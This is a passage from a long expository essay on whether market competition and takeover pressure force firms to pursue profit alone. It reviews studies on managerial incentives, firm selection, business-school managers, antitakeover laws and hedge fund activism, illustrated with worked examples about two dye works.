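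Owners don't have to base a manager's pay on revenue alone. In Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), owners choose how much weight to put on profit and revenue. If the owners of both dye works choose freely, they settle on one-fifth profit and four-fifths revenue, and each firm earns 11.52. With more competitors, the weight on revenue shrinks.

All of the gain comes from the rival's decision to cut its output from 4 to 3, and it does so only if it expects the other firm to be aggressive. If the owners change their manager's pay in secret, the rival keeps selling 4. The revenue maximizer then sells 5.5 and earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned by pursuing profit. (It still beats its rival, which earns 10, so selection by rank could favor even a secret revenue maximizer.)

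Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, tested this with a US rule that made listed companies disclose the details of executive pay from 2006 or 2007, depending on when their financial year ended. He looked at industries where one firm's expansion leads others to cut back, as in the dye market. About 15% of firms there already tied their chief executive's pay to revenue, and roughly another 10% started doing so in the first year of disclosure. Adoption was more than twice as common among firms with above-median market shares, which have more power to make rivals cut back. Rivals cut production in response to revenue-based pay only after it was disclosed. He found no similar rise in revenue-based pay in industries where firms respond to aggressive competition by competing more aggressively themselves.

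Sorting industries into these two kinds is difficult, and Bloomfield can't entirely rule out other causes, but the timing and the difference between large and small firms are hard to explain otherwise. In his account, the owners still want profit, but they have adapted by giving their managers a different goal. *Strategic incentives for market share* finds contracts that reward market share in car making and investment banking, and attributes the discounting that squeezed profits in the US car industry to such incentives. That would put the carmakers in the bottom right corner of the table.

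The result applies far beyond the revenue and dye examples. In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) study players whose goals differ from their actual payoffs. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion in a player's goals, some degree of distortion raises the player's actual payoff. Selection that lets higher earners multiply faster therefore won't eliminate these distortions, and the population won't converge on payoff maximizers.

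Heifetz and colleagues attribute this to the effect on opponents. A small departure from the best output reduces profit very little, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. If one dye works sells 4.1 instead of 4 and its rival doesn't react, it earns 15.99 instead of 16. But if the rival expects this and cuts its own output to 3.95, the first firm earns 16.2, a gain about twenty times as large as the loss.

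Opponents need some idea of a player's goals for this to work, but not a perfect one. Heifetz and colleagues also show that payoff maximizers need not prevail even when players observe each other's preferences imperfectly. The theorem doesn't identify which distortions are profitable in a given market. Aggression is profitable when firms compete on output, as in the dye example. Fershtman and Judd find that being less aggressive is profitable when firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price.

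A variant of the dye market shows how a more attractive aim could then raise profit. Suppose the two works sell slightly different dyes and set prices. Each sells 4 units if the prices are equal, and each euro of difference shifts one unit of sales to the cheaper firm. Each unit still costs €3 to make. Two profit maximizers charge €7 and earn €16 each. Now suppose the managers of one firm, known for their concern about the river, treat every unit as if it cost €6, to allow for the pollution. They charge €9, and the rival raises its own price to €8. The concerned firm sells 3 units and earns €18, more than before, while its rival earns €25. If both firms share the concern, they charge €10 and earn €28 each. So the concern raises a firm's profit whatever the rival's managers care about. The river may not benefit, though, because customers buy 8 units in every case and just pay more for them.

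### Which premises suffer

These results are often cited together as refutations of Friedman, but they have different consequences for the claim that competition leaves institutions with one aim.

| Mechanism | What the winner pursues | One aim or several? | Premise it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated bets | Growth of wealth | One | 3 |
| Ruin from random losses | Many possible goals, with payouts held back | Either | 3 |
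| Spite and imitation | Profit relative to rivals | One | 2 |
| Commitment | Whatever makes rivals respond favorably | Either | 3 |

The gambler who stakes 20% looks restrained but has only one aim, long-run growth, and sets every stake by a formula. This example weakens premise 3, that pursuing the rewarded result alone wins, only if the rewarded result is expected wealth. The premise still holds if that result is long-run growth.

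Spite undermines premise 2 as the economists stated it, because competition rewards a firm's position relative to its rivals rather than its profit. But spite makes narrowing worse, because the process ends with price equal to cost, and neither dye works has money left for wages or the river.

The danger of ruin leaves firms more room to pursue goals other than profit. Radner and Dutta take no position on what the surviving firms pursue, and their survival formula depends on how much money leaves the firm each year, whoever receives it. The cautious dye works could spend its €500,000 on the river and have the same 88% chance of lasting forever, if its owners allowed it. Spending its reserve on the river, however, would bring the firm closer to failure.

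Commitment is the most direct objection to premise 3, because a firm that pursues profit alone can earn less profit than one that doesn't. Commitment can favor a mixture of goals, as with the managers who weigh both profit and revenue, and sometimes even a concern for something outside the business. Whether these goals survive depends on how selection works. In the price-setting market, the firm that cares about the river earns 18, while a profit maximizer in its place would have earned 16, so its concern for the river helps it grow if profitable firms expand. But its rival earns 25, so the firm is eliminated first if investors drop whichever firm earns the least.

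## Whether competition removes firms or changes them

Every model of selection among firms assumes that less profitable firms either close or grow more slowly than the rest. Economists can use government records on individual companies and factories to check how strongly this happens in real markets.

### What markets reward

Suppose one dye factory makes 120 kilos of dye per worker per day and sells it at €8 a kilo. Another makes only 96 kilos but sells it at €10 because its customers are loyal. Both take in €960 per worker per day, so a researcher who sees only revenue will rate them as equally productive and miss that one survives through efficiency and the other through customer loyalty. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries whose records list prices and quantities separately. Producers that got more output from their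 inputs tended to charge less, so earlier studies based on revenue had underestimated how much efficiency and demand each affect survival.

Markets therefore select firms for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of profit. That leaves some room for other aims. If enough customers will pay extra for dye from a factory that keeps the river clean, cleaning the water need not put the factory out of business any sooner.

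The retained-earnings model also requires profit to lead to growth. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) looked for this link in *Corporate performances and market selection*, using records from about 1990 to 2004 on Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees. Productivity varied widely within industries, so there was room for selection. In 2004, a French firm at the 95th percentile of its industry produced between 2.5 and 13 times as much value per employee as one at the 5th, depending on the industry. The more productive firms were also clearly more profitable, but they hardly grew faster. Differences in productivity typically explained less than 5% of the variation in sales growth, and differences in profitability explained about 5%.

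A real advantage can still produce only a weak correlation. North and South, the dye companies, grow 10% and 8% a year. If luck also moved each company's growth up or down, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year, North's advantage would be almost undetectable in any one year. North would be the larger company only 58% of the time after ten years, and 74% of the time after a century.

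Bottazzi and colleagues therefore also averaged their figures over periods of four or five years, which should cancel some of the luck. The link between productivity and growth did not get stronger. In about half the industries they could no longer detect it, though averaging also left them with fewer observations. These regressions compare each firm with its own record, so they would miss a firm's permanent advantage. But when the researchers sorted firms by productivity, average growth was about the same in every group.

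An earlier version of the paper attributes this to "large degrees of behavioural freedom". A profitable firm can choose not to expand. If the family that owns the most profitable dye works in a region doesn't want to run a second one, South can go on paying for clean water without losing much market share.

The data don't cover closures, which are common. Bottazzi and colleagues cite evidence that about half of new firms are gone within five years. So selection could be weak among established firms and still strongly affect which firms close.

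### Closing plants or improving them

Economists have long known that firms in more competitive markets tend to be more productive. Competition might push every firm to improve, or it might close the worst ones. Either would raise the average, as in this example of five dye works:

| | Kilos per worker per day | Average | Best works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rivals arrive | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 100 | 120 |
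| The worst works closes | 90, 100, 110, 120 | 105 | 120 |
| Every works improves by 5 | 85, 95, 105, 115, 125 | 105 | 125 |

Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, separated the two explanations using data on American ready-mix concrete plants. Wet concrete starts to harden in the truck, so a plant competes only with others nearby, and the country has hundreds of separate markets for nearly the same product. The census recorded output in cubic yards, so high prices don't inflate measured productivity. Backus had about 7,400 plant records from 1982, 1987 and 1992. Roughly a third of plants disappeared between one census and the next, so if competition works mainly by closing weak plants, the effect should be visible in this industry.

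A very productive plant may deter rivals, which would make competition look bad for productivity. Backus avoided this problem by using building permits and local spending on roads to predict how many plants a market would have. Markets with more construction attract more plants, however productive the existing plants are.

Backus used timing to separate the effect of closures from improvement within plants. An owner decides whether to close a plant before knowing its next stroke of good or bad luck, so closures affect the surviving group through how productive the plants already were. Backus estimated each plant's underlying productivity at the previous census, with the effect of competition taken out, and controlled for it. If plants in crowded markets still did better, competition must have changed what happened inside them.

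A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of plants per square mile raised output from the same inputs by about 4%. Most of this gain, 3.4 percentage points, came from changes within plants. Closures contributed 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining quarter of a point came from more productive plants having larger market shares.

This method makes the strong assumption that owners do nothing to change their plant's underlying productivity, so Backus added a test that doesn't need it. As the table shows, closing the least productive plants doesn't change the productivity of the best one. But among concrete plants, productivity near the top of the range rose about as much with competition as productivity near the bottom, so closures can't be the whole explanation.

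Chad Syverson's *Market Structure and Productivity* had earlier explained the pattern in the same industry by selection. Where plants are close together, customers can easily switch, so inefficient producers struggle to stay profitable. Syverson expected both mechanisms to matter in practice, and Backus doesn't deny that inefficient plants close more often than efficient ones. But he finds that extra competition does little to widen this difference. That finding comes mostly from comparing different places. When he followed the same plants over time, the estimate was similar but far too imprecise to be conclusive.

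Closures may also matter more than their share of the 4% suggests, because the threat of closure can lead firms to adapt. In one of the theories Backus discusses, managers work harder because they fear bankruptcy. An owner who has seen a neighboring plant close may improve their own for that reason, and the statistics will show an improvement, not a closure.

Backus has only partial evidence on what the plants did differently. Plants in crowded markets specialized more in concrete and used more hours of management and other non-production work per hour of production work. He suggests that better managers may have cut waste or dismissed unproductive workers. He also cites research on American cement plants, which renegotiated work rules and contracts when imports surged in the 1980s.

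A plant can become more productive by letting less concrete harden in its trucks, which doesn't require it to give up anything it valued. It can also do so by abandoning work rules its employees cared about, which may mean dropping another aim. Both changes raise measured productivity, so productivity figures show that competition changes firms but not how much it narrows their aims.

### Profit that survivors leave behind

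Large retailers seem to pass up easy profits every day, which surviving firms would not do if competition were so strong that they needed every euro. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although incomes and competition differ widely between stores.

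Suppose a chain buys dye at €2 a packet and has two shops. At a price of p euros, the shop in the poorer district sells 10 − p packets and the other sells 14 − p. The most profitable prices are €6 and €8, which earn profits of €16 and €36, a total of €52. If both shops must charge the same price, the best is €7, which earns €50. The loss is proportionally small, but it recurs in every store and on every product. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year this way.

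The same chains do much better at setting their overall price level, since average prices differ between chains broadly as profit maximization would predict. A chain in poorer areas charges less than a chain in richer ones, but neither adjusts its prices much for stores that differ from the rest of the chain. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest managerial inertia as one reason. The chains may also be losing less profit than it appears, because committing to a uniform price can lead local rivals to keep their own prices higher.

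If inertia is the reason chains charge the same prices across their stores, Alchian's race explains how the practice lasts. When nearly every chain does it, none falls behind by doing so. A newcomer that set prices store by store could gain an advantage, but it would first need to match the incumbents in everything else.

Organizations that openly pursue aims other than profit also survive in competitive markets. Nonprofit hospitals in the United States have competed with for-profit ones for decades, and charitable foundations control Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which compete with ordinary companies worldwide. These cases are evidence against the claim that competition always eliminates other aims, but they are a poor measure of how far an organization can pursue such aims and still survive, because these organizations have other advantages. Nonprofit hospitals pay less tax, and a foundation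 that refuses to sell its controlling stake protects the company from takeover. A foundation may also be a more patient owner than most, and in Blume and Easley's models patience helps a firm survive.

### Changing managers' minds

If competition works mainly by adaptation, managers have to notice the pressure, know what would relieve it and decide to act. Friedman's argument did not depend on any of this, but when selection is weak, managers' beliefs matter much more. Two dye works with the same costs and rivals may behave differently for decades because one manager thinks good wages are part of running a decent business and the other thinks they are wasteful.

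Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, provide unusually direct evidence of this. They compared companies in the United States and Denmark before and after a chief executive with a business degree took over from one without. In the following five years, pay fell by 6% in the American companies and 3% in the Danish ones, relative to companies that had not made the change. Workers' share of the value the company produced fell by 5 and 3 percentage points respectively. Output, investment, employment and productivity did not rise, but profits did, and the return on assets increased by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries.

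Before companies appointed a business graduate, their wages and output had not been moving differently from those at other companies. This is evidence against the possibility that companies in trouble chose business graduates because they already planned to cut pay. The results were also similar when the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died, which makes it less likely that a crisis prompted the change. Among American companies whose chief executive retired, boards with more MBA holders were much more likely to choose a business graduate. The researchers used this difference to isolate the effect of the appointment and got similar estimates.

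Acemoglu and colleagues found the clearest difference between Danish managers with and without business degrees when foreign demand for their firms' products rose for reasons the managers had not caused. A 10% rise in value added per worker was associated with a 1.7% rise in wages under managers without business degrees, but no rise under those with them. When foreign demand fell, both groups behaved alike, probably because any manager finds it hard to cut wages outright.

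Both kinds of manager had slack, in the first section's sense, but only one kind shared it with the workers. Good wages can also raise profits, but productivity did not fall when wages did. Paying the old wages therefore seems to have been at least partly a separate aim, or a way for managers to avoid conflict. The evidence isn't conclusive, because more workers left after the change, especially the better paid, and some of the cost of losing them may take more than five years to appear.

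Competition doesn't explain this change well. The companies had survived while paying the higher wages, and it didn't take a new rival to make them stop. Acemoglu and colleagues point instead to what business schools taught, above all that a manager's job is to maximize value for shareholders, along with a fashion for "lean" companies. American companies emphasized both ideas more in their annual reports after a business graduate took over.

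People who already care less about sharing profits might be more likely to study business. The 2022 version of the paper tests this using role models who influenced Danish students' choice of degree, and concludes that the effect came from practices and values learned in business education, not from the kind of person who enrolls. The 2025 version adds that Danish managers with only an economics degree had no similar effect, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to exposure to economic reasoning in general.

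These ideas also spread between companies. Acemoglu and colleagues found that after the first firm in a group of similar size, region and industry appointed a business graduate, others in the group became more likely to follow. This looks like the imitation that Alchian described, but what the firms copied had moved money from workers to owners without making anyone more productive. The share of employees at listed American companies who worked under a business graduate rose from 35% in the 1980s to 55% by the late 2010s, and the researchers estimate that this increase accounts for about a fifth of the slowdown in American wage growth since 1980.

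The managers may still have been under pressure from shareholders. Boards appointed them, and American companies that appointed such managers had stock returns about 5% higher. Even where competition in product markets was weak enough for a company to pay its workers more, its shareholders had a reason to prefer a manager who wouldn't.

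## What managers do when the threat of takeover is lifted

Small shareholders who think managers are giving away their money can do little about it alone. A raider, an outsider who buys control of a company against its managers' wishes, can replace the managers and keep part of the resulting gain. American managers had good reason to fear raiders in the 1980s, but between 1985 and 1991 thirty states passed laws to make hostile takeovers harder. If fear of a takeover had been forcing managers to put profit first, managers at the companies these laws protected should have returned to their other aims.

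### How a takeover can override the owners' conscience

Shareholders may not want profit put first either. Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for fair trade coffee or an electric car and might want their companies to behave the same way. Hart and Zingales show how takeovers can nevertheless turn a company with such shareholders into a polluter, a process they call "amoral drift".

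Suppose a dye company earns €100 a share if it cleans its waste water. If it doesn't, it earns €110 a share but does €30 of damage per share to people downstream, none of whom own shares. A shareholder voting on whether to clean the water gives that damage a weight between 0 (ignoring it) and 1 (minding it as much as an equal loss of profit). Polluting brings €10 more profit per share, so the shareholder votes for clean water if the weight times €30 is more than €10, which means a weight above one third.

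Now suppose the board plans to keep the water clean, and the shares trade at €100. A raider who cares only about money offers €106 for every share that anyone will sell, however few that turns out to be. The raider also announces that, after getting more than half the shares, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at €103. Each shareholder can expect these amounts:

| | Bid fails | Bid succeeds |
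|---|---|---|
| Sell the share | €106 | €106 |
| Keep the share | €100 | €103 |

Selling pays better whether the bid succeeds or fails. If it fails, the seller can buy the share back for €100 and keep the difference. So everyone sells, and the raider stops cleaning the water and makes €4 a share.

This happens even if every shareholder would have voted for clean water. A vote affects profit and pollution only if it decides the result, so a voter can weigh the two against each other. A shareholder who sells to the raider gains €3 or €6 for certain, but affects the pollution only if their small holding decides whether the bid succeeds, which is very unlikely. Hart and Zingales assume that people care about damage only to the extent that they feel responsible for it, and a small seller hardly feels responsible. A board that expects a bid may also itself stop cleaning the water, to remove the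 raider's reason for bidding.

The drift is mostly toward pollution because an environmentalist who buys a dirty company to clean it up must pay at least €110 a share for something that will be worth €100. Everyone who wants the river clean would prefer that somebody else take that loss. In the model, people also don't feel responsible for damage they merely fail to prevent, and they get no lasting satisfaction from having prevented it. As evidence that people avoid moral choices when they can, Hart and Zingales cite a study in which 10% to 25% of households didn't answer the door after a warning that the visitor might be a fund-raiser.

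Shareholders would behave differently if they also felt guilty about damage they could have stopped, in proportion to their holdings. Someone who gave the damage full weight would then buy the dirty dye company and clean it up, but only if he already owned more than a third of it. If shareholders instead did what they would want everyone to do, anyone who gave the damage a weight above one fifth would refuse the raider's €106. Hart and Zingales also mention a 2007 model by Baron in which doing good does bring satisfaction and socially minded bidders buy up dirty companies. So the one-way drift depends on a particular view of morality, though that view seems a fair description of how most people treat their pension funds.

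Shareholder votes would remove the bias. The dye company would stay clean if most votes came from people with a weight above one third, and otherwise it would turn dirty. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of policy. American rules have often prevented this. In 1951, for example, a federal court allowed Greyhound to exclude from the shareholders' ballot a proposal to desegregate its buses.

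Hart and Zingales think the drift is weaker than it used to be. In Delaware, the legal home of about half of American listed companies, a raider can no longer easily pay shareholders who hold out much less than those who sell at once. Companies' defenses also effectively force raiders to win a shareholder vote first, and activist investors need other shareholders' votes too. But the drift can continue if directors and fund managers believe that the law requires them to maximize share value, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.

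### Broken promises and short sight

Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers described a case of this drift in 1988, arguing that a raider can profit by breaking unwritten promises that earlier managers made to employees. Suppose the dye works has always paid its young workers a little less than they were worth, on the understanding that it would look after them when they slowed down. A raider who cuts the older workers' pay keeps money they earned decades ago. This transfers wealth from workers to shareholders, and it can also make the firm less productive, because workers who no longer trust such promises have less reason to learn skills that only this firm can use.

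Jeremy Stein argued in the same year that the threat of takeover can make managers short-sighted. A company is cheap to buy when its share price is low, so managers who fear a raider try to keep the price high now, even if that costs the company money later. They are then pursuing the current share price, which is only a measure of the company's success, at the expense of the success it is meant to measure.

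On either account, productivity should eventually rise once managers feel safe. The more common view among economists was that takeovers stop managers from wasting the owners' money, so productivity should fall when the threat is lifted.

### Two plants in New York

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used the state laws to study this. They concentrated on "business combination" laws, which they considered the strictest. Under these laws, a raider whose stake passes a certain size must wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board agreed beforehand. Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed heavily and planned to repay the loans by selling parts of the company, so the delay could make a bid impossible to finance.

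The laws apply to companies incorporated in a state, wherever they do business. Suppose two plants are in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and the other by a company incorporated in California, which passed none. Both plants face the same local unions and recessions, so if wages rise after 1988 only at the first plant, New York's economy can't be the reason. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this kind of comparison with about 224,000 annual records of American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995. They allowed for local conditions by adjusting each plant's figures for what was happening at other plants in the same state that year.

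| | Typical level | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | $7.60 an hour | up 1.3% |
| White-collar wages | | up about 4% |
| Plants closed or sold each year | 9% | down 2.5 points |
| Plants built or bought each year | 6% | down 1.9 points |
| Productivity rank within the industry | | down 1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital | 21% | down 0.8 points |

The production workers' raise was about ten cents an hour. Their pay rose 0.9% in the year the law passed and 1.9% two or more years later, with no clear increase in the year before. The figure for white-collar workers is less reliable. It comes from a separate census of head offices and similar sites, which took place only every five years and didn't record where the offices were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't adjust it for local conditions.

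Plant closures and openings both fell by a large share of their usual rates. Protected firms shut down and built fewer plants, as well as selling and buying fewer, so the declines aren't just a side effect of fewer companies changing hands.

The fall in productivity supports the view that takeovers limit waste. Productivity didn't recover even after workers had time to learn new skills and long-term projects could mature. Two or more years after the laws passed, the fall had grown to about two percentiles. The fall in return on capital is less certain, since it nearly disappeared when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for large and small plants having different good and bad years.

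### Other aims or an easy life?

Higher pay and fewer closures are what one would expect from managers who cared about their workers and had been hiding it from raiders. The fall in openings is not, because new plants would have given more people work. It also doesn't fit the view, held by many economists, that managers used their freedom to build bigger companies. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no clear change in the number of plants, the number of employees or total output. Only the head office grew, with employment there rising by about a tenth.

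They suggest that managers mostly wanted a "quiet life", a phrase they take from the economist John Hicks, who called it the best of all monopoly profits. Closing a plant means laying people off and confronting unions, while opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting the balance of power among the company's managers. A manager who wants to avoid trouble will close and open fewer plants, and may pay higher wages to prevent disputes with workers.

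Kindness and a dislike of conflict would lead managers to the same decisions on wages and closures, so those decisions alone can't show which motive is at work. The fall in openings is more informative, and it suggests that managers wanted comfort. The larger raise for white-collar staff may suggest the same, since senior managers work with them, although the two wage figures come from different data.

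The managers' motive matters less to the argument about single objectives than to the question of what competition destroys. A quiet life is an aim other than profit, so if managers pursue it whenever they can, only the threat of takeover was keeping most of their attention on profit. But when the pressure returns, a manager who was avoiding arguments loses some comfort, while one who was keeping a promise to employees has to break it. The study also has no figures on pollution, bribery or safety, so it can't show whether protected managers were any more careful about how they made their money.

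### When competitors do the raider's work

At €7.50 a kilo, the dye works in the first section had no room for inefficiency. A law against takeovers would have made no difference there, because managers who sought a quiet life would have bankrupted the business. Giroud and Mueller (2009) tested this idea in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, using the same thirty laws and nearly 11,000 companies.

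They measured competition by adding up the squares of all the market shares in an industry, so a higher figure means less competition. Two firms with half the market each give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while twenty equal firms give 0.05. The average was 0.48 in the least competitive fifth of the sample, equivalent to about two equal firms per market, and 0.07 in the most competitive fifth, equivalent to about fifteen.

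Across all firms, the return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points after the laws, from an average of 7.4%. It fell by 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth and by only 0.1 in the most competitive fifth, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Wages, overhead and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak, though the wage figures come from the few companies that report them. Giroud and Mueller saw no sign of empire building. Spending on research, which might have risen if managers had become less short-sighted, didn't clearly change.

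Share prices followed the same pattern. When newspapers first reported that a state was planning such a law, the shares of affected companies in less competitive industries fell by about 0.5%, but those in more competitive industries hardly moved. Investors seem to have expected managers to take advantage of the law only where competition was weak.

If these results are right, strong competition for customers and a credible threat of takeover are partial substitutes, and either can make premise 1 of the argument hold. Giroud and Mueller add that managers in competitive industries may still have some slack, since the study shows only that the laws didn't give them more. They also acknowledge that national market shares can misrepresent competition where markets are local, as with cement.

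### Did the laws protect anyone?

All of these findings depend on the assumption that the laws made managers safer. Catan and Kahan (2014) argue in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* that the laws did very little to protect managers, because most companies already had a much stronger defense called a poison pill. The usual kind gives every shareholder except the raider the right to buy new shares at a discount once the raider's holding passes a certain limit.

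Suppose the dye company has 100 shares worth €10 each, and a raider buys 20 of them. The other shareholders may now buy two new shares at half price, €5 each, for every share they own. If they all do so, the company has 260 shares and €800 in new cash, which makes it worth €1,800, or €6.92 a share. The raider's stake shrinks from 20% of the company to less than 8% and loses almost a third of its value.

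A board can adopt a pill quickly without asking the shareholders, so a company that doesn't have one yet is nearly as safe as one that does. According to Catan and Kahan, no raider has ever taken over a company with this kind of pill in place. Delaware's courts had approved pills by 1986, two years before the state passed its business combination law. Such a law could have mattered more in some other states, where courts ruled against pills, but in the few cases where a target company had the law and couldn't use a pill, the raider won anyway.

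Catan and Kahan also repeated three earlier studies of antitakeover laws and found that the effects disappeared when they corrected the statistics. They found errors in other studies too, including wrong dates for the laws.

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, accept much of this criticism but don't think researchers should stop using the laws. They also object that managers already had protection before the business combination laws. Thirty-eight states had very strict antitakeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. Studies that begin in 1976 therefore count some of the safest years for managers as years of exposure to takeover.

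Some companies also helped bring about the laws that protected them. In July 1987, Mesa Petroleum announced that it planned to buy $15 million of Boeing's shares. Within two weeks, Washington's state legislature had met in special session and passed a law to protect Boeing. A company that can arrange this is hardly typical, and it may have been about to change in other ways.

Karpoff and Wittry tested seven outcomes, including return on assets, investment, overhead and debt. Business combination laws at first seemed to affect all seven. But when Karpoff and Wittry controlled for other laws, court rulings and the firms that had lobbied for the laws, the effect disappeared for four outcomes, including return on assets. Return on assets still fell when states passed certain other protections, including laws that explicitly permitted poison pills. This fits Catan and Kahan's view that the pill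 is the defense that matters, but it is also consistent with the idea that managers earn less for shareholders when they are safer from takeover.

### A fault in the method

Baker (2021), in *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?*, found a more general problem with the usual method. Because states passed their laws in different years, the method compares companies that have just come under a law with all the others, including those already under one.

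Suppose a law lowers profits by one point in its first year and by another point each year after that. One state passes it in 1985 and another in 1989. In 1989 profits fall by one point in both states, so comparing them shows no effect, even though both laws are reducing profits. If the decline in the first state is accelerating, the second state's law will seem to raise profits.

Baker reran Karpoff and Wittry's tests on the same seven outcomes. Correcting the data made the apparent effects stronger, if anything, with five of the seven now statistically significant. But year-by-year results did not support these effects. Some differences between protected and unprotected companies had begun before the laws passed, and others were estimated too imprecisely to be informative. Once he also stopped using already protected companies for comparison, the business combination laws had no consistent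 effect on any of the seven outcomes. For the laws that permitted poison pills, the only effect that remained under the most cautious method was a possible small rise in debt, whereas most theories predict that managers protected from takeover will borrow less.

According to Baker, the published version of Karpoff and Wittry's paper argues that the laws could still matter because managers who use a poison pill suffer for it. Baker finds this unconvincing, since investors who resent a blocked bid have no obvious reason to mind a pill more than a statute. He later retitled his paper *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (2023).

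### Which findings survive

The evidence that profits fell now looks weak. Baker tested return on assets directly and found no reliable change. He averaged over all industries, so he could have missed the effect that Giroud and Mueller claim exists only where competition is weak. But their figures for profits and costs come from the method he criticizes and would need retesting with a better one. The fall in share prices doesn't depend on that method, but it is still uncertain evidence because, as Karpoff and Wittry note, several other studies found no clear share-price reaction to business combination laws.

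Baker didn't retest wages, plant closures or openings, so these findings from Bertrand and Mullainathan have to be judged mainly by their own checks. The production workers' raise shrinks to 0.6%, which could easily be chance, when the comparison includes only companies from states that passed a law at some point. The fall in closures is more robust, appearing in every check they report, including one that uses only the years from 1987 on, when the strict older laws were long gone.

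Openings are harder to interpret. In the year before a law passed, companies about to gain protection opened or bought plants at a rate 1.7 points above what the comparison would predict. Bertrand and Mullainathan take this as reassurance that the decline in openings hadn't already begun. It could equally mean that these companies were changing for reasons unrelated to the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan's comparisons also include companies that already had protection, the practice Baker objects to.

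The legal objection applies to all of these results. If poison pills had already made managers safe from takeover, a business combination law can't have cut plant closures by a quarter. The objection would also weaken the conclusion that managers don't want to build empires. If the law made managers no safer, it gave them no new freedom to build empires, so we can't infer what they wanted from the fact that they didn't build them.

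Protection from takeover may also help some companies and harm others, which an average would hide. In a review of research on takeover defenses, Karpoff concludes that their costs and benefits differ between firms and over a single firm's life. A young company with a long project might benefit from the same freedom that lets an old one lose direction.

None of this affects the reasoning in Hart and Zingales, which depends only on a raider being able to buy a company without first winning its shareholders' votes. But poison pills have made such raids rare in the United States. The state laws seemed to offer a natural experiment on managers' other aims, though they probably changed too little to serve as one.

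## What firms give up under pressure from shareholders

As hostile raids became rare, activist hedge funds took over much of the raiders' work. A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions, is lightly regulated, and pays its managers a share of the returns. An activist fund buys a minority stake in a company, often a little over 5%, and presses the company's managers to cut costs, sell divisions or pay more cash to shareholders. It doesn't need to buy control. If the managers refuse, it can ask the other shareholders to elect new directors, and a poison pill doesn't stop them from voting.

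### After the fund arrives

In *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Brav, Jiang and Kim (2011) followed factories owned by American companies that hedge funds targeted between 1994 and 2007. Using census records, they could track a factory even after its owner sold it or left the stock market. They measured productivity by comparing each factory's output with what its industry typically produced from the same capital, labor and materials.

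Three years before an activist fund's campaign, the targeted companies' factories were slightly more productive than similar factories at other companies. They had lost that lead by the year the fund arrived, but were ahead again three years later. Targeted companies sold 23% of their factories within about three years, compared with 13% at other companies, and the sold factories improved under their new owners. Brav and colleagues estimate that getting rid of weak factories accounts for about a quarter of the targeted companies' productivity gain.

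Workers received little of the gain in productivity. Output per hour rose by at least 8.4% in three years, while hourly pay rose by 1.1%, too little to distinguish from no change. In heavily unionized industries hourly pay did rise, by 3.7%, but companies there cut jobs and hours.

Shleifer and Summers warned that workers who lose what their employer promised them may also become less productive. Here the workers became more productive, which counts against that part of the theory but doesn't show whether the companies broke any promises.

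### Would the firms have recovered anyway?

Funds often choose firms that have recently done badly. Suppose two dye works each earn 8% on their capital this year. The first has earned 8% for years, while the second earned 12% until recently. If a fund buys into the second firm and that firm's return rises to 10% while the first stays at 8%, comparing the two would attribute the 2-point gain to the fund, even though the return might have recovered anyway.

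deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, checked for this with 1,964 campaigns from 1994 to 2011. Targets seemed to improve when the researchers compared them with companies that had the same return on assets. When they chose companies whose returns had also been moving in the same direction, the improvement disappeared.

Brav and colleagues tested whether the improvements would have happened without the funds. Factories that had declined just as much but had no activist fund involved did not recover in the same way. Companies whose managers openly fought the fund improved slightly more than other targets, so the managers probably hadn't already planned the changes. The most persuasive test uses 199 cases in which a fund switched from a passive to an activist role while keeping the same stake. These companies improved relative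 to those where the funds stayed passive. However, a fund might switch because it has learned that a company is ready to improve.

The studies may disagree partly because they could follow different companies. About a quarter of targets leave the stock market within two years, mostly because another company buys them. deHaan and colleagues leave these companies out of their profit comparisons, but Brav and colleagues tracked some of the factories these companies had owned and found gains about three times as large as at companies that stayed on the market. deHaan and colleagues also find that nearly all the lasting gains in share price went to companies that were bought. Funds may therefore achieve more by finding a buyer than by reforming management.

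*The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Baker, 2021) used machine learning to estimate how likely each company was to become the target of an activist hedge fund, then compared targets with companies that had seemed equally likely to be targeted. It found no effect on profitability over five years, but payouts to shareholders rose, while investment and employment fell. A later review by Brav, Jiang and Li still concludes that, on average, activism improves companies' productivity, innovation and share price.

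If Baker is right, the targets cut jobs and investment without becoming more profitable. That would count against premise 3, which assumes that an institution gets more of what competition rewards when it drops its other aims.

### Good works attract attention

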